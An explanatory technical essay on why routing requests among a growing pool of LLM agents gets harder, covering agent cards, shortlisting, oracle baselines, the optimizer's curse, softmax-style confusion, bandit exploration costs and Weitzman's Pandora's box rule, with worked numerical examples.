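# Choosing the right agent from a large pool: why routing gets harder as the number of LLM agents grows

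## What a router decides and how its success is measured

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM inside a harness, the software that lets it call other programs, read the results and continue until it has finished a task. A company that runs several agents, such as one for email and another for travel bookings, needs a router to decide which agent gets each request. The router may be an LLM, a trained classifier or a search engine, and the agents it can choose from are called the pool.

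A router usually has only a written description of each agent to work from. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in 2025 so that one agent could hand work to another, this description has a fixed format called the agent card. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the card as a machine-readable file that gives the agent's identity, abilities, address and login method. One field lists the abilities, with tags and sample requests, and a routing agent reads it to decide whether to send the agent work. The agent's provider writes this field, and Ghumare calls the sample requests "closer to product copy than to documentation". The protocol does not show the router the agent's tools, memory, underlying model or plan.

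Pools differ enormously in size. *Towards Generalized Routing* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a router at China Mobile that serves about a dozen models and just over 20 agents. Public collections are far larger. One is skills.sh, a marketplace for skills, which are instruction files that an agent can open. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) reports that it had 2,179 entries on 16 January 2026 and 40,285 on 5 February. Of these, 46.3% shared a name with at least one other, so the marketplace probably offers much less variety than its size suggests. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the total across several sources at 2,014,000, but this can count the same skill once for each source. Full agents are scarcer, though *AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) includes nearly 10,000.

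### One request, routed two ways

*Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) studies an office assistant with 110 agents, which have 584 tools in total. Some agents do a single job, such as reporting the weather, while others can take many actions (the Gmail agent has at least 15). One test request was "email the team about Monday's deadline". This request is implicit because it names no program. "Send a Gmail" would be explicit and much easier to route.

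Flat routing gives the router all the options at once. The assistant sends an LLM the request together with the names and descriptions of all 584 tools, formatted as functions it can call. The model calls one or more of them, ideally Gmail's send function, and the assistant passes the job on. Similar tools make this difficult. Outlook also sends email, and either program would be acceptable here because the request doesn't specify one. Choosing a calendar or a project tracker would be a mistake, though the words "Monday" and "deadline" make it understandable.

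Shortlisting adds a search before the LLM chooses a tool. The search uses an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The assistant converts every tool description in advance. When a request comes in, the assistant converts it too and keeps the 20 tools whose numbers are closest to the request's. The LLM then chooses among those 20 without receiving the other 564 descriptions. The search takes about 50 milliseconds in Gillespie and Perry's set-up. Guo and colleagues' system instead matches the request to broad categories, such as travel or meetings, then loads the descriptions of the agents in those categories and has an LLM make the final pick.

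The retrieval gap is the performance lost when the search leaves every suitable tool off the shortlist, for example when no email tool makes the top 20 for an email request. The confusion gap is the performance lost when a suitable tool is on the list but the LLM picks the wrong one, such as the calendar instead of Gmail. Gillespie and Perry separated the two by building artificial shortlists that contained every suitable tool and filled the remaining places with random ones, so the search could not have caused any errors on those lists. They point out that this method probably understates confusion, because random tools are easier to reject than the similar tools a real search returns.

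### Models, tools, skills and agents

Research on routing deals with four kinds of candidate but does not always use distinct terms for them. For instance, Gillespie and Perry's "agents" are in effect sets of tools, and their router picks a tool.

A language model router sends each question to the model that seems most likely to answer it well. This is the easiest kind of routing to study because researchers can collect every model's answer to every question once and test any number of routers against those records. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains about 390,000 such answers from 33 models.

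A tool is a function that a model can call, such as a database query. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires each tool to have a name and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The tool's maker may also define the form of the output, and results must then conform to it. These definitions mean that a tool does roughly what its interface describes, although its output, such as a weather forecast, can still be wrong. A router that has matched the request to the correct tool has therefore done most of its work.

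Skills are a newer idea. *What are skills*, Agent Skills' introduction to the format, defines a skill as a folder containing a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and templates. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description, and it opens the full instructions when a task seems to match. The agent doing the work is therefore often its own router, which Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) call implicit routing in *Lost in Implicit Routing*. A skill's value depends on the agent that opens it. For *SkillsBench*, Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on the same 87 tasks, with and without suitable skills. Skills improved every combination's results, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

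A full agent plans, calls tools and corrects itself over many steps, and its ability shows only when it runs. Wu and colleagues start from this point, noting that two agents with similar descriptions may perform quite differently, while agents with different descriptions may perform equally well. The same model can also perform differently depending on its harness. With skills available, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 61.2% of the *SkillsBench* tasks in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. *HM-Router* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats each pairing of model and harness as a separate candidate. Its data cover 293 pairings, drawn from 73 models and 25 harnesses.

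So findings about one kind of candidate apply only partly to another. Experiments with tools and skills test how well a router chooses from a long list of descriptions, and the results should carry over to agent cards, which are also descriptions. But they reveal little about whether the agent behind a well-matched card will do the task well. Records of language models' performance show how well past results predict success on a new question, which also matters when routing among agents. But a fixed model's record stays valid for as long as the model is in use, whereas the owner of an A2A agent could replace the model or tools behind it without changing its card, and the router could not directly detect the change.

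### Scoring a router

When several candidates are acceptable, researchers often score the router's choices by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the router's picks that are acceptable. Recall is the share of the acceptable candidates that the router picked. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a kind of average that is low if either is low.

Suppose Gmail and Outlook are both acceptable for the email to the team, and the router picks only Gmail. Precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67, even though the user got what they wanted. If the company adds a third acceptable email program and the router still picks only Gmail, recall drops to 1/3 and F1 to 0.5.

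In Gillespie and Perry's catalogue, the average number of acceptable tools per request rises from 1.6 to 3.2 as the pool grows, so part of any fall in recall comes from having more acceptable tools to find. Precision does not have this problem, and neither does a simpler measure they also report, the share of requests for which the router finds at least one acceptable tool.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an acceptable choice. Gillespie and Perry had three linguists label 1,435 real requests. The linguists largely agreed on which tools were relevant but often disagreed on which was best. An agent's description is a weaker guide to what it can do than a tool's, so Wu and colleagues run the agents and have an LLM grade each outcome on a five-point scale, counting 4 or more as a success.

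Scores based on results need something to compare them with. Take three agents and four tasks:

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the team | solves | fails | fails |
| Summarise a contract | solves | fails | fails |
| Repair a spreadsheet | fails | solves | fails |
| Book a flight | fails | fails | solves |

A router that picks agents at random solves 1.33 of the four tasks on average. Sending every task to A, the best single agent, solves two. The oracle router, a hypothetical router that always picks an agent that succeeds if the pool has one, solves all four, which is the upper limit for any router. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) credits Shnitzer and colleagues with introducing the oracle router in 2023. A real router that solves three tasks beats the best single agent but is still one short of the limit.

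*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes the corresponding averages from the part of *LLMRouterBench* that uses 20 small language models. Blind choice was 48.8% accurate, the best single model 68.0%, the best of five learned routers 71.9%, and the oracle 91.6%. One of the five routers reached only 61.3%, which is worse than using the best single model every time.

Part of the gap between a router and the oracle may be impossible for any router to close. An LLM's answers can vary from run to run, and an oracle score computed from recorded results includes lucky successes as well as reliable ones. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives an extreme case of ten models that each succeed one time in ten, independently of one another. The oracle's score is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, which is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A router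 that must choose one model before seeing any answer can do no better than 10% on average. The effect was much smaller with 11 real models. Treating their runs as independent, Chen estimated it at 0.4, 3.5 and 5.1 percentage points on three standard tests of mathematics and science.

### Why an extra agent ought to be harmless

If we add a fourth agent, D, to the table and it fails every task, the oracle still solves all four tasks because it never has to use D. The blind router drops from 1.33 tasks to 1.

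Adding agents to a pool cannot make an oracle router, which knows each agent's chance of success, perform worse. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the chances that each of n agents succeeds at a task. The oracle picks the agent with the largest chance, and the largest of n + 1 numbers cannot be smaller than the largest of the first n. This assumes that the new agent doesn't change the other agents' chances and that passing it over adds no overhead. Under these assumptions, if a real system gets worse as its pool grows, the loss must come from limits on the information its router has, how much of that information it uses, and the resources available to it.

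A real router's score is the perfect router's score minus a shortfall. A new agent raises the perfect router's score if it can do something the others cannot, or can do it more reliably. It may also increase the shortfall, because the router has one more agent it could wrongly choose. Whether the larger pool is worth having depends on which effect is bigger, so the perfect router's score alone is not enough to judge it.

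The most obvious reason a router falls short of the oracle is that it doesn't know which model will succeed. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods, which reached similar accuracies well below the oracle's. More training data and larger text encoders helped only modestly. All the methods had to predict whether a model would succeed before it attempted the question, and a question's wording may not reveal whether a particular model will fail.

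An LLM can fail to choose the right agent even when that agent's description is in its prompt. The order of the list alone can affect its choice. Gillespie and Perry's router, for example, favoured tools near the top.

Better knowledge of the agents also takes a long time to gather. A router could in principle try every agent on each new kind of task, but the agents that Liu and colleagues tested took 15 minutes per run on average, and Wu and colleagues, who had thousands of agents available, tried only 20 on each task.

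## What mathematics predicts when a router picks from noisy estimates

A router chooses between agents using estimates of how well each will do, and the estimates contain errors. A simple statistical model shows how much quality the router loses to these errors as the pool grows. In the model, each agent's true quality on the task is a random draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of agents fall between −1 and 1. The router's estimate of each agent's quality equals the true quality plus a random error, also drawn from a normal distribution. The router picks the agent with the highest estimate.

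### How much a larger pool adds

Without errors, the router would always get the best agent. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, on gwern.net, puts the best of n normal draws at an average of 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 3.24 for 1,000 agents and 4.87 for a million. The gains therefore slow as the pool grows. Going from ten agents to 100 adds almost one standard deviation, but adding another full standard deviation takes more than 900 further agents. In the recorded results of *LLMRouterBench* (Li and colleagues), the oracle's score similarly rose most between a very small pool and a moderate one, and only marginally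 after that.

Errors reduce these figures by a fixed proportion. If the errors have a standard deviation of s, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), compared with 1 for the qualities, so the highest estimate is further above average by that factor. But on average, only 1/(1 + s²) of an estimate's distance above average reflects quality. Multiplying the two factors gives 1/√(1 + s²), which *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021) derives as the correlation between estimate and quality. When the errors are as large as the spread in quality (s = 1), the result is 0.71.

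| Agents in the pool | Quality of the best agent | Quality of the agent picked, s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

Every column rises, so in this model a larger pool always improves the result. The shortfall from the best agent also grows, from 0.45 with 10 agents to 0.95 with 1,000 when s = 1. A router with 1,000 agents and s = 2 does slightly worse than one with 10 agents that knows their quality exactly. With 100 agents and s = 2, halving s improves the result by 0.65, about twice the gain from adding 900 agents. Trying the agents out is one way to reduce the errors.

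### The optimizer's curse

With 1,000 agents and errors of 1, the highest estimate averages 4.58, but that agent's quality averages 2.29. This gap occurs even though the estimates are unbiased, meaning each agent's error averages zero. Picking the highest estimate favours agents whose errors are positive, and a larger pool contains more extreme errors.

Even if each agent's estimate is right on average, a router that picks the agent with the highest estimate will, on average, overestimate that agent or get it exactly right. The decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Call the picked agent P and the truly best agent B, and let an agent's error be its estimate minus its true quality. P's estimate is at least as high as B's, and P's quality is no higher than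 B's, so P's error is at least as high as B's. B's error averages zero, so P's error averages zero or more.

The optimizer's curse is strongest when the candidates are hard to tell apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three options whose estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.85 on average. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the average overestimate falls to 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The gaps between the top agents shrink as the pool grows. If agent quality is normally distributed, the best of ten agents leads the second-best by 0.54 standard deviations of quality on average, while the best of 1,000 leads by only about 0.29.

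*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect in an LLM that repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions. The system compared the versions on a small set of test items. Another 600 items, not used in the selection, gave a better measure of each version's quality. The winning versions scored too high on the small set, by roughly the amount that a statistical model of the noise predicted.

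The curse also inflates oracle scores, even when researchers average several runs of each model. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and each is run ten times. On average, the most successful model will get 7.9 answers right, so the oracle score would be 79% instead of the true 50%. *The Capability Frontier*, which ran 21 models ten times per question, found that this effect inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. The effect is smaller on real questions partly because the results of a model that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails vary little by chance. Chen gives an upper limit for the average error, √(ln M / 2k), for M models with k runs each. For 11 models with 30 runs each, the limit is 20 percentage points, which Chen considers too loose to use as a correction. Since the error tends to grow with the number of models, some of the widening gap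 between routers and the oracle in larger pools may be a measurement artefact.

A router can overestimate an agent's quality and still choose well. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic forecast, not in the decision. In the model above, with errors of 1, the best guess at an agent's quality is half its estimate. Halving every estimate leaves their order unchanged, so the router would pick the same agent. The choice can go wrong when some estimates are less reliable than others.

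### When extra agents make the result worse

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example. One box has a reliable label of 50 gold coins. Nine others each hold 45 coins but have very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. Someone who goes by the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins.

A pool of agents can work the same way. Suppose a router starts with ten familiar agents, whose qualities have mean 0 and spread 1, and knows each quality exactly. It picks the best agent, whose quality is 1.54 on average. The owner then adds 990 unfamiliar agents, which are worse on average, with mean −1, and more alike, with spread 0.5. The router's estimates of their qualities have errors with a spread of 2.

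If the router ranks all the agents by their raw estimates, it will almost always pick an unfamiliar one. The 990 estimates have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 2²), or 2.06, so the highest averages about 5.7, far above the best familiar agent. But quality accounts for only 0.25/4.25, or one seventeenth, of the variance in these estimates. An agent whose estimate is 6.7 above the group's mean has a quality only about 0.4 above it, on average. The router's average result therefore drops from 1.54 to about −0.6. Adding far fewer unfamiliar agents would still do damage. A single one would have the highest estimate about 12% of the time, and if there were ten, one of them would have it about two-thirds of the time.

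The remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the mean of its group and moves less reliable estimates further. Here, the router replaces an unfamiliar agent's estimate with −1 + (estimate + 1)/17. An estimate of 5.7 becomes −0.6, while the familiar agents keep their exact values, so the router picks the best familiar agent. An unfamiliar agent would need a raw estimate of about 42 to displace a familiar agent of quality 1.54.

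A router that uses shrinkage can still benefit from new agents. Suppose the 990 new agents were as good as the familiar ten, with mean 0 and spread 1, and the errors were still 2. A router using raw estimates would again almost always pick a new agent, and its result would fall from 1.54 to 1.45. With shrinkage, the router would switch only when a new agent still looked better after the correction, and its result would rise to about 1.7.

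The shrunken estimate is a posterior mean: an agent's expected quality given its estimate, the reliability of that estimate and what is known about its group. Smith and Winkler advised ranking options by posterior mean. If a router does this and its posterior means are correct, adding agents cannot make it worse off on average, provided that considering them takes no extra resources. Suppose the router would choose agent A from the old pool. A is still available in the larger pool, and the router switches to a new agent, B, only if B has a higher posterior mean. Correct posterior means stay correct after selection: agents with a posterior mean of 0.8 average 0.8, even among those the router picks. So the router gains on average when it switches, and otherwise it still gets A. Unlike the oracle router, it doesn't need each agent's true chance of success. Its estimates can be very uncertain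 as long as the posterior means account for that uncertainty correctly.

That is still a demanding condition. If the router in the example assumed the errors were 0.5 when they were really 2, it would shrink the estimates by only half, turn 5.7 into about 2.3, and usually pick an unfamiliar agent. If it assumed they were 1, it would nearly always stay with a familiar agent. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian methods are sensitive to such assumptions, and arguably more so when they are applied to selected winners. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary distributions would come from. A router could take them from its records of similar agents, but a new kind of agent may have no good comparison. Shrinking the new estimates too much makes the router miss good new agents but keeps its old result, while shrinking them too little can leave it worse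 off than before.

The gap between the best answer available in a pool and the one the router picks can also widen in small pools. *OrchSLM* (2026) combined up to seven small language models. The share of questions that at least one model answered correctly kept rising with each added model, but the router's accuracy typically peaked at three or four models.

### Luce's choice rule

A router can also pick the wrong agent from a long list when the right one has the best score. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for such imperfect choices: the chance of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. If an option with score v has strength eᵛ, Luce's rule becomes the softmax formula, which LLMs use to turn scores into probabilities. When the right agent's score is higher than every rival's by a lead of L, the router picks it with probability

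e^L / (e^L + n − 1).

With a lead of 5, e^L is about 148. The router picks the right agent 94% of the time from a pool of ten, 60% from a pool of 100 and 13% from a pool of 1,000. It is right half the time when the pool has 149 agents. Each rival has only 1/148 of the right agent's weight, so one alone would rarely be picked over it, but 999 together outweigh it. Researchers have fitted a curve to LLMs' accuracy as skill libraries grow, and it has the same form when its exponent is 1.

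The router needs a larger lead to maintain its accuracy as the pool grows. *Sessa* (2026) proves that a lead of ln((n − 1)/δ) is enough to keep the share of wrong picks at or below δ. For 95% accuracy, this lead is 5.2 with ten agents, 7.6 with 100 and 9.9 with 1,000, rising by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in the pool. Adding agents doesn't increase the router's actual lead, because the right agent's description stays the same.

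Research on attention, the step in which an LLM weighs the parts of its input against each other, suggests that leads in real models are limited. Attention also uses the softmax formula, and *Softmax is not Enough* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if all scores stay within a fixed range, every item's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n. In two of Google's Gemma models, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 and 5.8 across the components that compute attention. A gap of 5.7 gives one item among 1,000 at most 23% of the weight. But the widest gap in the smaller model was 14.8, enough to single out one item among thousands, and a model can combine many such components before it chooses. These measurements make a lead of around 5 plausible, but they don't show that LLM routers have one.

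Software can widen every lead by dividing the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested this on tables of cards. The best temperature for eight cards failed at 48 cards and above, and the best one for 32 cards failed at 256 and above. A temperature that fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards. But lowering the temperature helps only if the right item has the highest score. The paper also describes networks trained to find the highest-priority item in sets of up to 16. With thousands of items, the gaps between neighbouring priorities were smaller than the small errors in the networks' scores, and the networks ranked items by class instead of by priority. A router that always takes the highest score avoids Luce's kind of confusion, but estimation error can still make it choose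 the wrong agent.

### Near-duplicates and equals

Near-duplicate agents reduce the correct agent's lead over its closest rival. Suppose a company has ten agents and a user wants to send an email. The current email agent leads eight of the others by 5, but it leads an older email agent with almost the same description by only 0.5. The router has a 60% chance of picking the current agent, compared with 94% if all nine rivals were 5 behind. One near-duplicate lowers the chance of a correct pick about as much as 90 extra ordinary agents would.

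That matters only if the older agent is worse at sending email. If both work equally well, the router picks one of them 97% of the time. If the older one no longer works, 37% of requests go to a broken agent. The expected loss is the chance of each wrong pick times the resulting drop in quality, summed over all wrong picks. The worst additions to a pool are therefore agents that look like the right one but perform much worse.

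By the same reasoning, a larger pool does not reduce accuracy under Luce's rule if the proportion of suitable agents and their lead over the others stay the same. Suppose one agent in ten is suitable, and each suitable agent leads all the unsuitable ones by 5. The router then picks a suitable agent 94% of the time, whether the pool has ten agents, 100 or 1,000. With the lead fixed, accuracy falls only if unsuitable agents increase in number proportionally faster than suitable ones. That is likely for a specialised task in a general marketplace, but less likely for a common task that many providers compete to do.

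### Where real pools depart from the models

Both models treat the agents as independent, but agents built on the same LLM tend to succeed and fail together. Suppose three-quarters of the variance in quality is common to all the agents. The best of 1,000 then exceeds the pool's average by 1.62 instead of 3.24. With errors of 1, the agent the router picks exceeds the average by only 0.72 instead of 2.29.

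Errors can also be shared between agents, which reduces overestimation. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which two equally good options each receive an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker picks an overestimated option. If the errors are always the same, this happens only 50% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is correct on average. An error that raises every agent's estimate equally cannot change their ranking. Luce's rule doesn't account for shared errors. It treats 100 copies of an unsuitable agent as 100 separate chances to go wrong, but a router that gives identical copies identical scores would rank either all of them above the right agent or none of them.

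The size of the errors also varies between agents, because a router will usually know more about an agent with a long record than about a new one. The shape of the error distribution matters too. Normal errors are rarely extreme, which is why the optimizer's curse grows so slowly in the model. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) cites the worst case for independent errors that all follow the same distribution, whatever its shape. The curse can then reach (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations, which is 2.1 for ten agents and 22 for 1,000, compared with 1.5 and 3.2 for normal errors. Rare but huge overestimates do the most harm. Luce's rule is equivalent to adding a random error to each score and picking the highest total, and those errors are large more often than normal ones. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, a lead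 of 5 would win about 73% of the time among 1,000 agents, compared with 13% under Luce's rule.

The errors also may not average zero, because providers have a reason to exaggerate on their agent cards. A router that trusts the cards will tend to pick the agents whose providers exaggerate most, and a larger pool is likely to contain more extreme exaggerations.

The right agent's lead also varies by request. It is large for "Send a Gmail" and small for "email the team". If the lead is 8 for half of requests and 2 for the other half, it still averages 5, but accuracy is 72% with ten agents, 52% with 100 and 38% with 1,000. This router starts out less accurate than one with a constant lead of 5, but its accuracy falls much more gradually as the pool grows, because added agents make it fail on the vague requests long before they affect the explicit ones.

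## What it costs to learn how good each agent is

A router can improve its estimates of how good each agent is by giving agents tasks and recording the results, but every trial uses up a task. Statisticians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. In the routing version, T tasks arrive one at a time, and the router gives each task to one of K agents and sees only that agent's result. Running every agent on every task would show the other results too, but as *ParetoBandit* (2026) points out, it would multiply the cost by K.

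The router therefore has to divide its tasks between exploration, or trying agents whose success rates are still uncertain, and using the agent with the best record so far. Regret measures how many successes the router loses by choosing weaker agents. If the best agent solves 70% of tasks and the router sends 100 tasks to an agent that solves 60%, those tasks add 10 to its regret. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, note that regret is usually measured against the best single agent or, if the router takes the request into account, against the best rule for matching requests to agents.

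In the worst case, even the best method has regret of order √(KT). Roughly, this is because the router can give each agent about T/K trials, after which its estimate of an agent's success rate is typically wrong by about √(K/T), ignoring constant factors. It can't reliably distinguish agents that differ by less than this. If it keeps picking an agent that is worse than the best by that margin, it loses about √(K/T) per task, or √(KT) in total.

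With 10,000 tasks and ten agents, √(KT) is 316, about 3% of the tasks. With 1,000 agents it is 3,162, or 32%, and the router would need a million tasks to bring the share back to 3%. Most of this increase comes from seeing only one result per task. If the router saw every agent's result, worst-case regret would grow with √(T ln K), which is only about 260 for 1,000 agents. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) compared the two conditions with six models and 60,000 requests, and regret was always lower when the router saw all the results.

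### Finding the best agent

An operator might prefer to test the agents first and then use only the winner. The error in a measured success rate shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the gap between two agents quadruples the runs needed to tell them apart. Take one agent that solves 70% of tasks and another that solves 60%. A standard test has a 5% risk of reporting a difference between equal agents and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs it needs for each agent is

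(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1²,

or about 350. If the second agent solved 65%, the test would need almost 1,400.

Testing 1,000 agents at 350 runs each takes 350,000 runs. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested averaged 15 minutes per run, so at that rate the testing would take ten years of running time, though many agents can run at once. If ability differs between ten types of task and the operator wants to measure it on each, the total is 3.5 million runs.

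Even 350 runs per agent would not reliably identify the best one. If one agent solves 70% of tasks and the other 999 solve 60%, some of the 999 will score higher by luck, and the best agent will finish first only about 70% of the time. *Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the chance of picking the wrong agent. The limit is the sum, over all rivals, of exp(−Δ²/4σ²), where Δ is how far the rival's true success rate falls below the best agent's and σ measures the error in each score. By this formula, 990 runs per agent are enough to guarantee at least a 95% chance of picking the best agent in this pool.

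Testing every agent equally is wasteful, however, because a few runs are enough to rule out a poor one. If the operator drops agents as soon as they are clearly worse, the total number of runs grows roughly with the sum of 1/gap² over the agents, where the gap is how far an agent's success rate falls below the best agent's. An agent 40 points behind the best needs only a sixteenth as many runs as one 10 points behind. In a pool where the best agent solves 70% of tasks, 99 agents solve 60% and 900 solve 30%, this would cut the 350,000 runs to about 55,000. Most of the remaining runs go to agents close to the best, where a mistake matters least. Telling a 70% agent from a 69% one takes about 33,000 runs of each, but picking the wrong one loses only one task in 100.

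### Settling for a good agent

An operator can avoid testing every agent by looking for a good one instead of the best. If the operator picks agents at random, the chance that n picks include none from the top 1% is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 299 picks, whether the pool has 10,000 agents or a million. For the top 10%, 29 picks are enough. The operator still has to find out which of the sampled agents are good, but the amount of testing no longer depends on the size of the pool.

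Suppose a router has T tasks and the agents' success rates range evenly from 0 to 100%. To keep things simple, suppose also that one trial reveals an agent's rate. Each trial fails half the time on average, so trying m agents loses about m/2 tasks. The best of them falls short of 100% by about 1/m, so giving it the remaining tasks loses about T/m more. With 10,000 tasks, sampling ten agents loses about 1,000 tasks and sampling 1,000 loses about 510. The loss is smallest, at about 141 tasks, when the router samples about 141 agents. In general, the best number of agents to sample and the number of tasks lost are both about √(2T). According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020), Berry and colleagues proved in 1997 that no method can lose less when there are unlimited agents and each task either succeeds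 or fails.

Bayati and colleagues extend this to large finite pools. They show that with K agents and T tasks, regret must be at least on the order of the smaller of K and √T, so a pool counts as large once K exceeds √T. For 10,000 tasks, a large pool has more than 100 agents. A router that samples √T agents and ignores the rest comes close to this minimum regret.

They also found that such a router hardly needs to explore deliberately. A greedy router tries each agent once, then always uses the one with the best average so far. This is risky in a small pool. With two agents that solve 90% and 60% of tasks, there is a 6% chance that the better one fails its first task while the other succeeds. The better agent's average is then zero, and the other's can never fall to zero, so the router never tries the better agent again. In a large pool, there are many good agents, so if the one in use starts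 to fail, its average soon drops below another's and the router switches. In Bayati and colleagues' simulations, a greedy router working with a random sample of agents outperformed all the methods that explored deliberately. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports a similar advantage when the number of tasks is fairly small.

All of this depends on good agents being common. Bayati and colleagues' main results assume that the share of agents within a given distance of a perfect score is proportional to that distance. That may be reasonable for summarising documents, which many agents do well. But if only three agents in a pool of 10,000 can handle a specialised tax form, 299 random picks have about a 9% chance of including one. A router would do better sampling from a shortlist, as long as the right agents are on it.

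### Learning about one agent from another

A second approach uses each result to learn about several agents at once. LinUCB, which Lihong Li and colleagues introduced in 2010 to recommend news articles, does this by describing each option with a list of numbers called features. Guan and colleagues use it to assign tasks to agents. Their six features are a constant, the similarity between the agent's description and the task, and the agent's current load, speed, reputation and availability.

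LinUCB assumes that an agent's expected result is a weighted sum of its features, x, with the same unknown weights, θ, for every agent. It keeps two running records. A, a square table of numbers, records which features the chosen agents have had so far, and b records the features multiplied by the results. After an agent with features x gets result r, the router adds xxᵀ to A and rx to b. Its estimate of the weights is A⁻¹b. The router then picks the agent with the highest value of

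xᵀθ + β√(xᵀA⁻¹x),

using its estimate for θ. The first term is the predicted result. The second is an uncertainty bonus, which is large for agents whose features the router has rarely seen, and β sets how much the router explores.

Suppose there are only two features, "can browse the web" and "can run code", each 1 or 0, and β is 1. A starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and b as zeros, so a browsing agent and a coding agent each have a prediction of 0 and a bonus of 1. The router tries a browsing agent, which succeeds. The first diagonal entry of A rises to 2 and the first entry of b to 1. The prediction for every browsing agent, including those the router has never tried, is now 1/2, and the bonus is √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. Their total of 1.21 exceeds the coding agents' 1, so the router picks a browsing agent again. After nine trials in total, six of them successes,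 the prediction is 0.6 and the bonus 0.32. The total is now 0.92, which is below the coding agents' 1, so the router tries a coding agent.

Guan and colleagues prove that regret then grows roughly as d√T, where d is the number of features, with no dependence on the number of agents. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this guarantee is better than √(KT) once the pool has more than d² agents, or 36 with their six features.

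The saving depends on the features capturing what makes agents differ. If two agents have identical features but solve 70% and 40% of tasks, LinUCB gives both the same prediction however many results it collects. Near-duplicate agent cards could easily cause this. The reputation feature can separate such agents, but only after the router has tried each of them. The guarantee also assumes that the best agent is always among the candidates given to LinUCB, but in Guan and colleagues' system a scoring step first cuts the pool to a shortlist, which may leave that agent out.

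### Paying to inspect an agent

In a third approach, the router pays to learn more about an agent only if the agent might turn out to be much better than the current choice. The economist Martin Weitzman found the best way to do this in 1979, for a person choosing among closed boxes with prizes of unknown value. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, explain the rule. Each box has a known fee, c, and a known distribution of possible values, v. Its reservation value, σ, is the solution of

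c = E[max(v − σ, 0)],

where E means the average over the possible values. If the searcher already has something worth σ, the expected gain from opening the box exactly equals the fee. The searcher opens boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stops once the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation value of every unopened box.

Weitzman's example can be applied to two agents. Agent A's work will be worth either $55 or $100, with equal chances, and it costs $15 to test which. Agent B's work has a 20% chance of being worth $240 and is otherwise worth nothing, and its test costs $20. For A, half of (100 − σ) must equal 15, so σ is $70. For B, a fifth of (240 − σ) must equal 20, so σ is $140. The router should test B first, even though A's work is worth more on average ($77.50 against $48) and A costs less to test. If B's work turns out to be worth $240, the router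 stops and doesn't pay to test A. Otherwise it tests A. The expected profit is $78, compared with $75 if it tests A first.

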